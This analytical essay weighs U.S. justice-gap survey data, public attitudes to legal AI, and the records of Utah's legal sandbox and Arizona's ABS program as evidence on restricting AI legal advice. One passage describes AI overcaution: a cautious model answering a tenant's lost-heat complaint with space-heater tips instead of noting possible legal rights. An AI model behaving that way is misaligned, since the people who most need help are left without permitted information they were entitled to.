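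The Legal Services Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed* still cited the 92 percent figure in 2026 as coming from LSC's most recent survey. An organization asking for money has a reason to prefer a large estimate of need, but the method is public, so anyone can check how LSC reached the figure. The survey's timing, during the COVID-19 pandemic, probably does not explain the result either, because LSC's 2017 survey found that 86 percent of low-income people's problems received inadequate legal help or none. The two surveys' designs differ too much for an exact comparison.

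A second measure in the same study covers only people who asked for help. For four weeks in October 2021, the legal aid organizations that LSC funds recorded every eligible problem people brought them, which comes to about 1.9 million a year. They gave no help with 49 percent of these problems and expected to give too little help to resolve 44 percent of the rest. Altogether, 71 percent, or 1.4 million problems a year, got too little help or none. This is better evidence of unmet demand than the 92 percent figure, though it leaves out people who gave up before finishing intake and those who went to other organizations.

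The reasons legal aid organizations turn people away suggest where a chatbot might be useful. Of the rejected problems, 52 percent fell outside the priorities that each organization sets because its funding is limited, and another 18 percent met the priorities but the organization had no funds to handle them. The remaining 30 percent were rejected because staff lost touch with the person or ran into a similar obstacle. A chatbot has no waiting list and would not have to call anyone back, although someone who can't keep up with a legal aid office may also struggle to follow a chatbot's instructions through to a hearing.

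### How much of the gap is thwarted demand

The 92 percent includes every substantial problem for which a person did not seek legal help, even if they settled it themselves. The Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap* (2022) gives separate rates for seeking help and for not getting enough, so subtraction can separate the problems for which people sought no help from those for which they sought help but got too little. In the table, low income means up to about $34,700 for a family of four, and higher income means about $111,000 or more.

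| Out of 100 problems with a substantial impact | Low income | Middle income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sought legal help and got enough | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Sought legal help but did not get enough | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| Did not seek legal help | 75 | 70 | 68 |

In 75 of the low-income group's 92 unmet problems, nobody looked for legal help. In the other 17, someone looked but didn't get enough. People in the higher-income group did not look much more often, but when they did, they got enough help about two thirds of the time, compared with about a third for the low-income group. Income therefore matters at least as much after people start looking for legal help as before. The higher-income figures are less precise because they rest on only 320 problems.

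If minor problems are included, the difference between rich and poor nearly disappears. The higher-income group got too little legal help or none for 90 percent of its problems, and the low-income group for 93 percent. Families with six-figure incomes are not excluded from the legal system 90 percent of the time, so most of these must be problems that people thought were too small for a lawyer or could handle themselves. A figure of about 90 percent is therefore weak evidence of exclusion by itself, and the 14-point difference on serious problems is much better evidence.

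A restriction on AI advice could also hurt people who are not poor. Families in the table's middle group generally earn too much for LSC-funded legal aid, and they got enough help with only 14 percent of their substantial problems. But poorer people may have more at stake in each problem. In Sandefur's survey, 51 percent of the situations that low-income people described had led to harm such as lost income, fear or damaged health, compared with 30 percent for high-income people.

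Global estimates are harder to interpret. The World Justice Project, which surveys people's experience of the law in many countries, says more than 5 billion people live in a global justice gap. Its *Redefining People-Centered Justice* (2026) describes them as unable to resolve everyday legal problems or to benefit from the protections and opportunities the law should provide. The second part could cover a worker whose employer provides no contract, and advice about labor law would not produce one. The 5 billion figure is therefore not an estimate of how many people a legal chatbot would help.

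The organization's own polling in the United States is also less bleak than the 92 percent figure. According to the American Bar Foundation's summary, 66 percent of Americans reported a legal problem in the previous two years, but 63 percent thought they could get all the legal help they needed, and 86 percent thought they knew their rights. But people considered only about half of their problems fully resolved, so some of this confidence may be misplaced. The poll also covered people of all incomes. When LSC asked adults whether they could find a lawyer they could afford for a serious problem such as an eviction, only 45 percent of those with low incomes were at least somewhat confident, compared with 73 percent of those with higher incomes.

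### Why people do not go to lawyers

People with an unmet need may have wanted help and failed to get it, may not have known that the law could help, or may have chosen to handle the problem alone. AI advice would affect each group differently, so it matters how common each one is.

Sandefur's study asked about particular events. Interviewers spent an hour or more with each of 668 randomly selected adults, usually at home. If someone reported any situations, the interviewer picked one at random and asked for its full history. When people had gone to nobody outside their family and friends, the most common reason was that they saw no need for advice (46 percent). In 24 percent of cases they thought it would make no difference, and in 9 percent they did not know where or how to get it. Cost played a part in 17 percent.

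LSC found that 46 percent of low-income people who had not sought legal help for at least one problem gave cost as a reason. This figure is not directly comparable with Sandefur's, which seems to contradict it, because LSC counted people and Sandefur counted situations. Someone who put off a divorce because of the lawyer's fee and ignored four billing errors as not worth the trouble counts in LSC's figure as a person deterred by cost. Sandefur would probably have asked that person about a billing error. Sandefur also included people of all incomes and asked about outside advisers of any kind, many of whom charge nothing.

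Other surveys also suggest that cost is seldom the main reason people don't go to a lawyer. In LSC's 2017 survey, it ranked third, after being unsure whether the problem was legal and dealing with it alone. A 2020 survey of 10,058 Americans by two justice research institutes found that people mostly avoided lawyers because they thought they didn't need one, or that the problem wasn't legal or suited to a lawyer. *Examining Real Demand Legal Services*, a law review article, cites an Oregon study in which only 11 percent of respondents mentioned worrying about cost.

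Cost matters more once people start looking for help. Among low-income people who sought legal help and did not get enough, 61 percent told LSC that more help was too expensive. The surveys may understate how much cost matters before people start looking. Someone who has always assumed that lawyers are for other people may never ask what one costs, and may then tell an interviewer that they saw no need for advice.

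Many people do not connect their problems with the law. Residents of the city Sandefur studied described only 9 percent of their situations as legal, but 56 percent as bad luck, part of life or part of God's plan. They had used or considered a lawyer for 39 percent of the situations they thought were legal, and for 14 percent of the rest. In the LSC survey, low-income people believed that a lawyer could help with only 24 percent of their problems, and higher-income people with 31 percent. More than half of Americans also wrongly think they have a right to an attorney in civil cases, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *Harris Poll*, a July 2024 survey of 2,096 adults. A tenant who believes this may go to an eviction hearing expecting the court to provide a lawyer.

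Some people who handle a problem alone are right to do so. In *Access to What?*, Sandefur (2019) argues that the real goal is a lawful resolution, and that lawyers describe the crisis as a shortage of legal services because they sell legal services. The essay cites a study in which people using do-it-yourself divorce kits made fewer errors on their applications than attorneys did. In another study, researchers randomly offered a supervised law student's help to some people who were appealing a decision on unemployment benefits, and those who received no offer won just as often. But Sandefur also warns that people can be "disastrously wrong" about managing alone, because they are overconfident or resigned to something they could change. Surveys that record only whether a person got legal help don't show whether going without it was a mistake.

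### What AI advice could and could not fill

People who already want legal help and can't get enough of it have the clearest use for an AI assistant. When low-income people in the LSC survey talked to a lawyer, they wanted advice about their specific situation for 59 percent of problems, representation in court for 39 percent, and help filling out forms for 35 percent. A chatbot can give advice and help with forms, but it can't represent someone in court. The most common request, advice about a specific situation, is also the one that unauthorized-practice rules and OpenAI's clause on tailored advice cover.

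LSC is trying to use AI for this purpose. Its report *The Next Frontier* makes seven recommendations for helping the roughly 130 organizations LSC funds adopt AI and other technology (LawNext, *LSC Issues Blueprint for Narrowing the Justice Gap Through Technology Innovation*, 2026). A law that made legal aid societies liable for their chatbots' advice, as the original S7263 would have done, would burden the organizations with the most experience serving these clients.

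A general chatbot has an advantage over both a lawyer and a specialized legal website for people who do not know that their problem is legal. A tenant can complain to it about a cold apartment without thinking of the law, and the chatbot can mention that withholding heat may violate the lease or the housing code. Licensing rules allow this, but a model trained to be cautious could instead reply with tips on space heaters. Over-refusal may therefore be especially harmful to people who don't know enough to ask again.

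AI is less likely to help people who think nothing can be done about their problem, particularly if they are right. Only 28 percent of low-income Americans told LSC that the civil legal system treats people like them fairly, compared with 45 percent of the higher-income group. The National Law Review's *The Justice Gap in Practice* (2026) reports a poll by the nonprofit Equal Justice Works in which nearly eight in ten Americans of all incomes saw the legal system as unfair. Sandefur writes that judges and staff in some lower courts ignore their own rules on evidence and the burden of proof unless lawyers are present. Good advice helps less in such a court. Changing the rules can help more people than advising them one by one. In 2014, New York's chief judge ordered debt owners to document the amount they claimed when they filed a suit. The number of debt suits then fell dramatically, which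 spared many defendants who might never have asked anyone for advice.

People in Sandefur's city got no outside help with most situations, which bears on the worry that people will give up good lawyers for bad chatbots. They dealt with 46 percent of situations by themselves, did nothing about another 16 percent, relied only on family and friends for 16 percent, and had help from someone outside their circle for 22 percent. Even that outside help seldom came from lawyers. People consulted an attorney in 5 percent of the situations that did not involve a court and in 42 percent of those that did, though only 36 of the situations studied in detail involved a court.

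If AI users resembled the people in Sandefur's survey, the share giving up a lawyer would be far below the three-quarters limit in the example of Rosa and Paul. But they may not, because someone who bothers to ask a chatbot about a lease may be someone who would otherwise have called a lawyer. The margin is also narrower for court cases, where lawyers are more common and mistakes are more serious.

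### The same distinction in health care

Surveys of access to medical care usually count only needs that the patient recognizes. A typical question is whether, in the past year, the person needed care but delayed it or went without because of the cost. Someone who mistook chest pain for indigestion, and so saw no need for a doctor, would answer no. The Justice Gap study also counts people who did not know they needed help, so its percentages are not comparable with those from the medical surveys.

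Shortage figures, such as the one Senator Padilla's office gave for mental health providers, count everyone who lives in a shortage area, including many people who will never look for a therapist. Axios's figure for how many people ask ChatGPT about their health each day shows that demand is large, but not how many of those people lack insurance or a doctor. It counts a well-insured patient who wants to understand a test result before an appointment the same as someone deciding whether they can avoid a trip to the emergency room.

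A medical chatbot also meets less of the need than a legal one might. Rosa could win her case with a well-drafted answer to the court, but a patient who learns from a chatbot that they have a kidney infection still needs an antibiotic, which the chatbot can't prescribe. Advice helps uninsured people most when it tells them which symptoms can wait and which can't. A vague answer that always recommends seeing a doctor gives them little they can use.

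Many problems with health care, such as a denied insurance claim or a wrong hospital bill, are partly legal. Low-income people in the LSC survey sought legal help for only 13 percent of their problems with health care, compared with 33 percent for family and safety and 41 percent for wills and estates. Challenging a bill doesn't require a prescription, so written advice could be enough for this kind of problem.

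### Public attitudes to legal AI

People who need advice would not necessarily accept it from a machine. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 German adults in June 2025. Respondents read a story in which a tenant and a landlord each use AI to learn about their rights, fail to agree and go to court, where another AI proposes a settlement without a human judge. They then described the risks and benefits in their own words and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

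The average rating for AI legal consultation was 3.29, slightly more favorable than neutral. AI mediation scored 3.28, although the European Union's AI Act treats mediation, but not consultation, as high-risk. Respondents worried most about errors, followed by gaps in the AI's knowledge and the lack of a human element. The benefit they mentioned most was help with procedure, such as drafting documents and laying out options, followed by savings of time and money. Fewer than 5 percent of answers mentioned that easier drafting could lead to more lawsuits, one of the main worries of Curl and colleagues.

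People who thought AI recommendations were fair were more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks. For consultation, older people and people further to the right politically were also more likely to think this, and people with a middle level of education were more likely to than those with the least. Neither how often respondents used AI nor their opinion of the German legal system made a significant difference, so the study provides no evidence that distrust of courts drives people toward AI. Together, these factors explained only about 11 percent of the variation in ratings.

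The study does not show whether poorer people are more willing to accept the risks, because the analysis did not include income. The respondents belonged to an online panel, and 259 of the 858 who began the questionnaire did not finish it. People who find reading or computers difficult, and who may most need help with a legal letter, were therefore probably less likely to be counted. Most respondents were also imagining someone else's dispute, and a tenant about to face a hearing may judge the risks differently.

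### Who is ready to use AI for legal help

Interviews by students at Stanford Law School (2024) suggest that the people most used to AI are not those with the greatest need. In autumn 2023 the students interviewed 43 adults, about half over Zoom and the rest in the lobby of a family courthouse in Santa Clara County, California. Everyone received the same fictional eviction notice and tried to deal with it using ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing Chat.

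The people at the courthouse, who were there about their own legal matter or with a friend or relative, were more often beginners with AI. Regular users were more likely to have joined by Zoom and to be white and male, and they felt more confident about resolving a legal problem without help. There was no clear pattern by age. The interviews therefore don't support the idea that AI reaches the neediest people first, but they are only weak evidence against it. The sample was small, and an online survey company had recruited the Zoom participants, who were likely to be comfortable with technology. ChatGPT was also only about a year old at the time, so many of the beginners may since have become regular users.

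Experience affected what people got from the chatbot. One beginner typed only "renters rights," while someone with more practice asked about eviction rights in Florida and a regular user asked for a list of useful websites. The more specific requests produced more relevant answers. An assistant that asked users questions would narrow this difference, but a restriction that made it reply in generalities would widen it, because practiced users know how to ask again.

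Language may matter as much as experience. The students held three interviews in Spanish and one in Mandarin, and found that Bing Chat could respond to questions in languages other than English. If a legal aid office has no Mandarin speaker, a tenant who speaks only Mandarin may have nobody to ask besides a chatbot, or only a bilingual child. Four interviews cannot show how good the answers were, and such a tenant would have trouble catching a translation error.

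The students also asked what people would do next, and the most common answer was to call or write to someone. Continuing the chat was the least popular choice among both beginners and regular users. This suggests that some people treat a chatbot as a first step and would still look for human help. The answers don't show what people would do without a chatbot, because they had already read the chatbot's answer when they chose. The eviction was also fictional, so they could say they would call someone without having to do it.

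People's opinions of AI advice are a poor guide to its quality or to how they will use it. Beginners rated the experience 4.3 out of 6 for helpfulness, close to the regular users' 4.7, even though the beginners' broad questions got less relevant answers. The chatbots often left out rights or steps without saying so, and users who had never seen a full list had no reason to think anything was missing. Average trust rose from 2.3 to 3.4 out of 6 after a single session, before anyone had checked whether the advice was right. Several people who said they did not trust the chatbot still accepted details from its answers without question, such as the number of days a local ordinance allowed.

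## Regulators' records and a newspaper investigation in Utah and Arizona

Utah and Arizona have tried letting more kinds of provider offer legal help, a change whose effects cannot be seen in surveys of people who go without it. In August 2020, the two states' supreme courts, which regulate lawyers, loosened rules that had reserved legal services for lawyers and the firms they own. Some of the new providers planned to use software to give legal advice, so their record is relevant to AI assistants, although human lawyers have done most of the work so far.

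### What each state changed

Two kinds of rule keep newcomers out of legal services. Unauthorized practice of law (UPL) rules limit who may give legal help. Rule 5.4 of the model ethics code, which most states have adopted in some form, bars lawyers from sharing fees or firm ownership with nonlawyers. Under that rule, a law firm can't sell shares to outside investors to pay for software or make its chief engineer a partner.

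Arizona permanently repealed its version of Rule 5.4 but did not change its UPL rules. A firm with outside owners can apply for a license as an alternative business structure (ABS) and sell legal services, but the license does not authorize anyone new to practice law. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, became an ABS so that it could hire lawyers to advise its customers.

Utah changed more rules, but only for a trial period that ends in 2027. It created a regulatory sandbox, a supervised program in which approved providers can get a waiver of Rule 5.4, the UPL rules or both. A new Office of Legal Services Innovation vets applicants, collects data from them and receives complaints. One provider, Rasa, uses AI-enabled software and nonlawyer staff to tell people whether they can clear their criminal records, and helps them do it. In Stanford Law School's *Relaxing the Ban on Non-Lawyer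 Ownership*, Rasa's founder credits the sandbox with making the company possible and describes the service as a joint effort of "the tech, the staff, and the lawyers."

In its founding order, the Utah court also sensibly told the office to weigh the risk to consumers against the legal services they can currently get, and to set thresholds for acceptable harm, similar to the break-even harm rate. But the office has only a rough proxy for the harm rate and no data on what consumers would otherwise do.

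Two research groups have studied the reforms most closely, and both have ties to them. *Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Ricca and colleagues, 2022) discloses that Ricca was the founding director of Utah's innovation office and still sat on its executive committee. The other group works at IAALS, the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System at the University of Denver, which published the model that Utah largely followed. The group's *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) covers the program up to February 2025, though most of its service data end in January 2024. Both groups are open about gaps in the data, but they have reasons to hope the reforms succeed.

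### Who the new providers served

For the 2022 study, Engstrom and colleagues read the public application and approval papers of all 57 providers that the two states had authorized by June 30 of that year. Utah had authorized 39 and Arizona 19, with one authorized by both. The researchers also interviewed 18 of the providers. Of the 57, 84 percent served consumers or small businesses rather than large companies, but "consumers" includes both a retired surgeon planning an estate and someone who can't pay a hospital bill.

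The only providers that aimed mainly to serve poor people were Utah nonprofits operating under waivers of the UPL rules. Two of them, the community organizations Holy Cross Ministries and AAA Fair Credit, were training people to give free legal advice about medical debt, fill in documents and negotiate with creditors. Someone with a hospital bill might already go to a credit counselor for help with a budget, and the waiver would let a trained member of the same staff explain whether the debt was valid.

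The states also differ in the areas of law that providers asked to work in. The table gives Engstrom and colleagues' counts for five areas in June 2022. A provider could ask for several.

| Area of law | Utah (39 providers) | Arizona (19 providers) |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 14 | 8 |
| Accidents and injuries | 13 | 4 |
| Consumer finance | 12 | 1 |
| Public benefits | 10 | 0 |
| Landlord and tenant | 8 | 0 |

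Eight new providers in Utah and none in Arizona planned to offer services that could help a tenant facing eviction. Some providers had not yet started work. Cornett and colleagues ranked the areas in which providers actually delivered services each month. Housing never ranked above fifth, and from September 2022 it was no longer among the leading areas. Business services ranked first from then on, followed by immigration and services for members of the military and veterans. The ranking gives no figures for areas outside the top few, so providers may still have helped some tenants.

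By April 30, 2025, Arizona's program had 136 firms, seven times as many as in 2022, so it is now a better test of whether outside ownership brings help to the poor. Yet Utah still had the only nonprofits focused on people with low incomes, according to Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads*, an interview about the follow-up study.

One reason is that firms are drawn to an ABS license mainly because it lets them take on investors and share profits with them, and a nonprofit has no profits to share. A debt counseling charity lacks permission for its counselors to give legal advice, and Arizona's ABS license does not provide it. Arizona also has separate programs that license people who are not lawyers to do limited legal work, and these may have drawn in some of the people and organizations that would otherwise have used a sandbox. The finding is therefore good evidence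 that UPL rules are what stop such charities from giving advice, but weaker evidence that Arizona as a whole did less for the poor.

The IAALS evaluation does not report clients' incomes, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the Stanford finding. In July 2023, IAALS surveyed 90 organizations that had applied to the sandbox, and 35 replied. Many listed serving neglected communities or charging low prices among their goals, and they rated about three quarters of their goals as achieved at least as well as expected. But the ratings were self-assessments, and companies that had done badly had less reason to reply. A few months before the survey, the Utah Supreme Court had admitted that there was "very little data" on whether and how consumers were benefiting.

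The fourth part of IAALS's *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, scheduled for January 2026, is a social return analysis. It divides the estimated social and economic value the sandbox created by the resources used. This ratio can help a court decide whether the program is worth its cost. The ratio alone would not show who received the value, because a thousand dollars saved by a small company counts the same as a thousand saved by a tenant.

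### Why Utah's program shrank and Arizona's grew

Utah had 39 providers in 2022 and 11 in April 2025, according to Stanford's figures. The number rose to 51 by January 2024, then fell after the court decided that most of these providers did not belong in the program.

The office was short of money and staff from early on. Grants paid for the first two years, and a volunteer committee reviewed applications. Applicants told IAALS of long delays and changing requirements, and the office accepted no new applications between February 2023 and January 2024. In March 2023 the court introduced fees, handed administration to the Utah State Bar and began requiring applicants to offer something that could reach people poorly served by the legal market.

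In September 2024 the court began requiring every provider to show that its authorization would help it reach underserved consumers in Utah, and those that could not had to leave. The court explained that many "low-innovation" providers, the office's label for those whose models departed least from an ordinary law firm, were taking up staff time without helping much. In January 2024 the label applied to 37 of the 51 providers. A later order excluded firms that were not reaching underserved Utahns and whose only novelty was that people other than lawyers owned them or shared their profits, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Stanford's researchers add that Utah's regulators were worried that such firms were concentrated in personal injury work.

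The new test covers whom a provider helps as well as whether it does harm. It may have hurt poor Utahns little if the departing firms mostly served people in other states or people who could already find a lawyer. But nobody has published a study of what those firms' clients did next. Immigration help is the clearest reason for concern, because it was the second most common kind of service in the sandbox in the last months of 2023 and the program no longer accepts its providers. Some immigration clients may have moved to ordinary lawyers, but others may have gone without help.

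The bar's role in the change is another reason for caution. Much of the feedback that the court addressed in March 2023 came from lawyers, who compete with sandbox providers. In a *President's Message* (2023) to members, the Utah State Bar's president praised the changes and predicted that both consumers and members would benefit.

Fees could also work against the court's aim. Early in 2025 the office announced a flat fee of $5,000 a year. A company with $1 million in revenue from its sandbox services would spend half a percent of that revenue on the fee, while a charity that gives free advice would have to raise the full amount from donors.

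Arizona had none of these limits. Its regulators treat an ABS much like any other law firm, so it can work in any area of law and need not show that it serves the poor. The rule change is permanent, so investors need not worry that a firm's license will expire when a pilot ends. Private equity funds and companies that finance lawsuits have bought into many of the new firms. A growing share of the firms work on personal injury cases and mass torts, in which thousands of people sue over the same product or event.

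Investors have good reason to choose injury cases. Injury lawyers usually take a percentage of what the client wins, so a firm that advertises heavily can earn a great deal from clients who pay nothing in advance. Because of this arrangement, injured people could already find a lawyer more easily than a tenant who owes $2,000 in rent could. *Crossing the Rubicon*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, warns that private equity could use Arizona's program to combine law firms, marketers, claim collectors and medical clinics into a single "litigation colossus." Even if that doesn't happen, removing the limits on ownership drew money toward profitable cases, and poor people's most common legal problems are mostly unprofitable.

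### Utah's complaint figures

Utah's regulator defined three kinds of harm to consumers: getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failing to exercise a legal right, and buying an unnecessary or unsuitable service. By January 2024 the sandbox's providers had delivered 76,216 services, and the regulator had received 14 complaints, nine of which concerned one of these harms.

Cornett and colleagues report one harm-related complaint for every 8,468 services, which matches nine complaints in 76,216 services. They also report one complaint of any kind for every 4,011 services, but 14 complaints in 76,216 services is one in 5,444. A rate of one in 4,011 would require about 19 complaints. The evaluators took that rate directly from the regulator's activity report for January 2024, so the office may have counted complaints differently in two parts of that report.

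Cornett and colleagues also write that clients complained about "less than 0.01%" of services. The fourteen complaints amount to 0.018 percent, nearly twice that, and even the nine about harm amount to 0.012 percent. All these percentages are tiny, and correcting them does not make the sandbox look dangerous. But IAALS's *Alternative Business Structures in the U.S* (2025) had already presented both mistaken figures to the public in May 2025, under a heading about the lack of evidence of increased consumer harm.

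The bigger problem is that a complaint rate can understate the rate of harm. Harmed clients have to notice the harm, connect it with the provider's work, know where to complain and think it worth the trouble. The table shows how much higher the true harm rate would be if only some of them complained.

| Share of harmed clients who complain | Services that did harm | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 1 in 8,468 |
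| 1 in 10 | 90 | 1 in 847 |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 1 in 85 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 1 in 8.5 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, since the nine complaints are consistent with both 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100, the harm rate would be 1.2 percent, well below the break-even rate for any of the three invented tenants, so the sandbox would still look safe by most standards. At 1 in 1,000, it would be almost 12 percent, which Rosa should accept and Denise should not.

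The last row is more plausible than it may seem, because clients are unlikely to notice errors in some kinds of legal work. For most of the sandbox's first 18 months of ranked data, its most common service was end-of-life planning, such as drafting wills. A client with a badly drafted will is unlikely to discover the mistake, and the heirs may discover it decades later. Someone who is wrongly told that they have no case will probably drop it and be grateful for the advice. By contrast, a client notices at once when a provider is rude or does not return calls. Five of the 11 complaints that Utah received up to June 2022 were about matters such as a provider's tone or manner.

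The change in complaints over time is also hard to explain by quality alone. Utah had one complaint for every 2,123 services up to June 2022, which implies about 23,350 services. Over the next 19 months, providers delivered almost 53,000 more, but total complaints rose only from 11 to 14. That is one new complaint for about every 17,600 services, roughly an eighth of the earlier rate. Legal work is unlikely to have become eight times better so quickly, but the mix of services did change in autumn 2022, when business and military work overtook wills and family law. If the regulator had in fact received 19 complaints by January 2024, the rate fell only to about a third of its earlier level.

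Nine is also a small number. Even if every harmed client had complained, nine complaints could have arisen by chance from an underlying rate anywhere between about 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 18,500 services. If the average client bought three services, about one client in 2,800 complained of harm.

Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca (2025), in *Legal Innovation After Reform*, concluded from five years of data that consumer harm "remains minimal." According to LawNext, they put Utah's ratio of harm to services at about 1 in 5,869 and counted 20 complaints up to April 2025. This ratio may not measure the same thing as the earlier 1 in 8,468, so the apparent rise in harm of more than 40 percent may not be real. Multiplying 5,869 by all 20 complaints gives about 117,000 services, roughly what the sandbox would have reached at its late-2023 pace. If they calculated the ratio this way, it should be compared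 with the 1 in 5,444 for complaints of every kind, and the rate barely changed.

Utah has made little use of methods that detect harm better than complaints do. An auditor who reads a sample of finished work can find mistakes that the client never noticed. The office carried out three such audits, all of providers in its middle category of innovation, and found no substantial harm and work that was at least satisfactory. This is more reassuring than the absence of complaints, but three audits are too few to judge all 51 providers. In 2023 the court accepted the criticism that waiting for complaints was too passive, and ordered providers to send surveys to their clients. Surveys would identify dissatisfied clients who never complain, but not clients who are content with bad advice.

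The public record has become thinner since then. The office published its last monthly activity report in January 2024 and removed the whole archive from its website early in 2025. It now posts monthly figures again, but with less detail. When a provider leaves the sandbox, the office also replaces the provider's approval papers with a notice of departure. An outside researcher studying what happened to the clients of the 40 or so departed providers would now struggle even to find out what those providers did.

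### Comparing complaints with those against lawyers

To judge whether a harm rate of 1 in 85 is high, we would need the same figure for ordinary lawyers, and no state publishes one. Cornett and colleagues point out that nobody systematically collects comparable data on the quality of traditional legal services.

In 2022, Engstrom and colleagues tried to estimate a comparable complaint rate for lawyers. An American Bar Association survey suggested one complaint a year for every 15 lawyers, and statistics from legal aid organizations suggested that a lawyer provides about 215 services a year. The researchers concluded that lawyers receive one complaint for every 2,150 services, almost the same as the sandbox's 1 in 2,123 at the time. But 15 times 215 is 3,225, not 2,150. On the corrected figure, sandbox providers had drawn about 50% more complaints per service than lawyers, so the claim that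 the two were "generally on par" was too favorable to the sandbox.

By January 2024 the comparison had reversed, and the sandbox's rate of 1 in 5,444 was better than the lawyers' 1 in 3,225. Neither result deserves much weight. Legal aid lawyers handle many short matters, but a private lawyer might handle only 50 cases a year, which would make the lawyers' rate 1 in 750. Opponents and other non-clients can also complain about a lawyer.

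State records show that complaint rates have little to do with the quality of lawyers' work. In 2023, Utah had 631 complaints and 9,432 active lawyers, or one complaint for every 15 lawyers, according to IAALS. Arizona had 2,797 charges and 25,820 lawyers, or one for every nine. Arizona's rate was about 60 percent higher, probably because the two states differ in what they count or in how easy it is to complain.

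There is no count of the services that Arizona's ABS firms provide. IAALS reported 24 charges by May 2025, up from none in 2022. Seven were about poor communication and four about dishonesty or misrepresentation, while 11 had no recorded subject. Two charges led to formal complaints against ABS firms and two to complaints against the lawyers responsible for the firms' compliance. Whether 24 is low or high depends on how many thousands of clients the firms had and where those clients lived.

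### The Arizona Republic investigation

In February 2026 the Arizona Republic published a series by Laura Gersony that made Arizona's program look much worse than the official record did. According to LawNext, the newspaper interviewed people who said the firms had hurt them, read court records and examined how the firms did business. It looked for harm anywhere, including in other states, whereas the Stanford researchers had relied on disciplinary orders that Arizona's regulators had published.

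The Republic found that clients, prosecutors and others had accused more than a dozen ABS firms of harming clients or breaking consumer protection laws. Several allegedly targeted vulnerable people, including some in financial distress. Alabama prosecutors were investigating one firm's connection to what they called a deceptive scheme that "commoditized" car accident victims. In California, a federal judge said another firm was after a "quick buck" when it used misleading terms to get authors to leave a class-action settlement. A woman in Texas settled with a firm she had accused of flooding her phone with illegal automated calls and messages.

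Many of the firms had little to do with Arizona. At least half did business in other states, and only a tenth emphasized Arizona in their marketing. Some worked more like call centers, advertising nationally for injured people and passing the cases on to other lawyers. One belonged to Joe Gorga, a reality television star from New Jersey who is not a lawyer and has no connection to Arizona.

This helps explain how the official record could show so few problems. The woman in Texas was not a client and had no lawyer of her own to report. An accident victim in Alabama would be more likely to complain to an Alabama prosecutor than to a regulator in Phoenix. If half of the firms find customers outside Arizona, even an honest count of the state's disciplinary cases will miss much of what goes wrong.

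The state's oversight was also weak. It had disciplined only two firms, in ways the Republic called mild, and a third might lose its license. Several members of the committee that advises the court on licenses also earned money by advising applicants. Ann Timmer, the state's chief justice, defended the program and told the newspaper that it was "unrealistic to think that we can monitor people all the time."

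Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, replied that regulators should take the allegations seriously, but that no data show whether ABS firms harm consumers more often than other law firms do. Her objection is strong, because although the accused firms number more than a dozen, around a tenth of the total, nobody has similarly investigated 136 ordinary injury firms that advertise as heavily. Lawyer-owned firms also buy leads and make misleading claims. Some of the accused firms may turn out to have done nothing wrong, since allegations are not findings.

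But without a comparison, neither the Republic nor the Stanford researchers can show whether outside ownership caused the harm. The investigation does establish that a program can have almost no official complaints while prosecutors, a judge and customers in several states are making serious accusations against its members. This is direct evidence that complaint counts can miss harm, which was only an arithmetical possibility in Utah's case.

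A better study would match ABS firms with ordinary firms of similar size that handle the same kinds of injury, and compare how much money clients keep after fees. It would also record what clients would have done without the firm, which IAALS lists as an unanswered question. Someone with a good injury claim could probably have found another lawyer to take the case for a share of the winnings. An ABS firm that serves such a client badly therefore does more damage, relative to the client's alternative, than a debt advocate who makes a mistake for someone with no other help.

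Arizona's regulators responded quickly. At a meeting on February 10, 2026, they backed rules that would restrict firms run as call centers and make clear that the licenses exist to benefit Arizona's residents and companies. The chair of the oversight committee proposed requiring firms to benefit them "at least in part." A national advertiser with one office in Phoenix might meet that condition, which is much weaker than Utah's requirement that providers reach underserved Utahns.

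Other states have resisted outside ownership of law firms. Illinois has outlawed sharing fees with out-of-state ABS firms, according to Law360's *Ill. Gov. Signs Bill Restricting PE Role In Legal Industry*. Tennessee considered whether outside ownership would help its residents get legal services and decided against allowing it, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Tennessee decides against non-lawyer investors owning firms*. These decisions concern who may own a law firm, so a legislature that cited them as a reason to stop charities or software from giving advice would be relying on evidence about a different rule.

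### What carries over to AI advice

Arizona's experience is the least relevant to chatbots. Its ABS firms sell the work of lawyers, and the worst accusations concern how firms found customers and what they told those customers. The accusations don't show how often a machine's legal advice is wrong. An AI company could cause similar harm if it earned money by steering users to particular law firms, but a rule against undisclosed referral fees would address that.

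Utah's waivers for the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) are more relevant, but the sandbox's harm figures are still mostly about lawyers. Lawyers, their employees, or form-filling software with a lawyer involved delivered 60,284 of the 76,216 services, or 79 percent. Cornett and colleagues report that other people and software delivered the remaining 13,932, but this leaves 2,000 services unaccounted for. Their percentages fit 15,932, so the printed number is probably an error. Lawyers also had some involvement in the services delivered by these other people and software.

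The data do not separate complaints about lawyers from complaints about everyone else. The rate of harm-related complaints for the 15,932 other services could therefore be anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,770, depending on how many of the nine complaints concerned them. The published figures also do not separate advice from software and advice from a trained person, so they contain neither a complaint rate nor a harm rate for software alone.

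The office graded providers by how innovative they were, and a chatbot that advised tenants without a lawyer's involvement would presumably have received the highest grade. Only one provider ever received that grade, and it withdrew without serving anyone. In 2022, six Utah providers were planning software that would practice law. One of them, 1LAW, a subsidiary of an injury firm, was developing a free chatbot to give limited legal advice. Engstrom and colleagues could not tell from the applications how much of this software was in use. Three years later, Stanford's researchers said the sandbox had not attracted the kinds of technology its regulators had perhaps hoped for.

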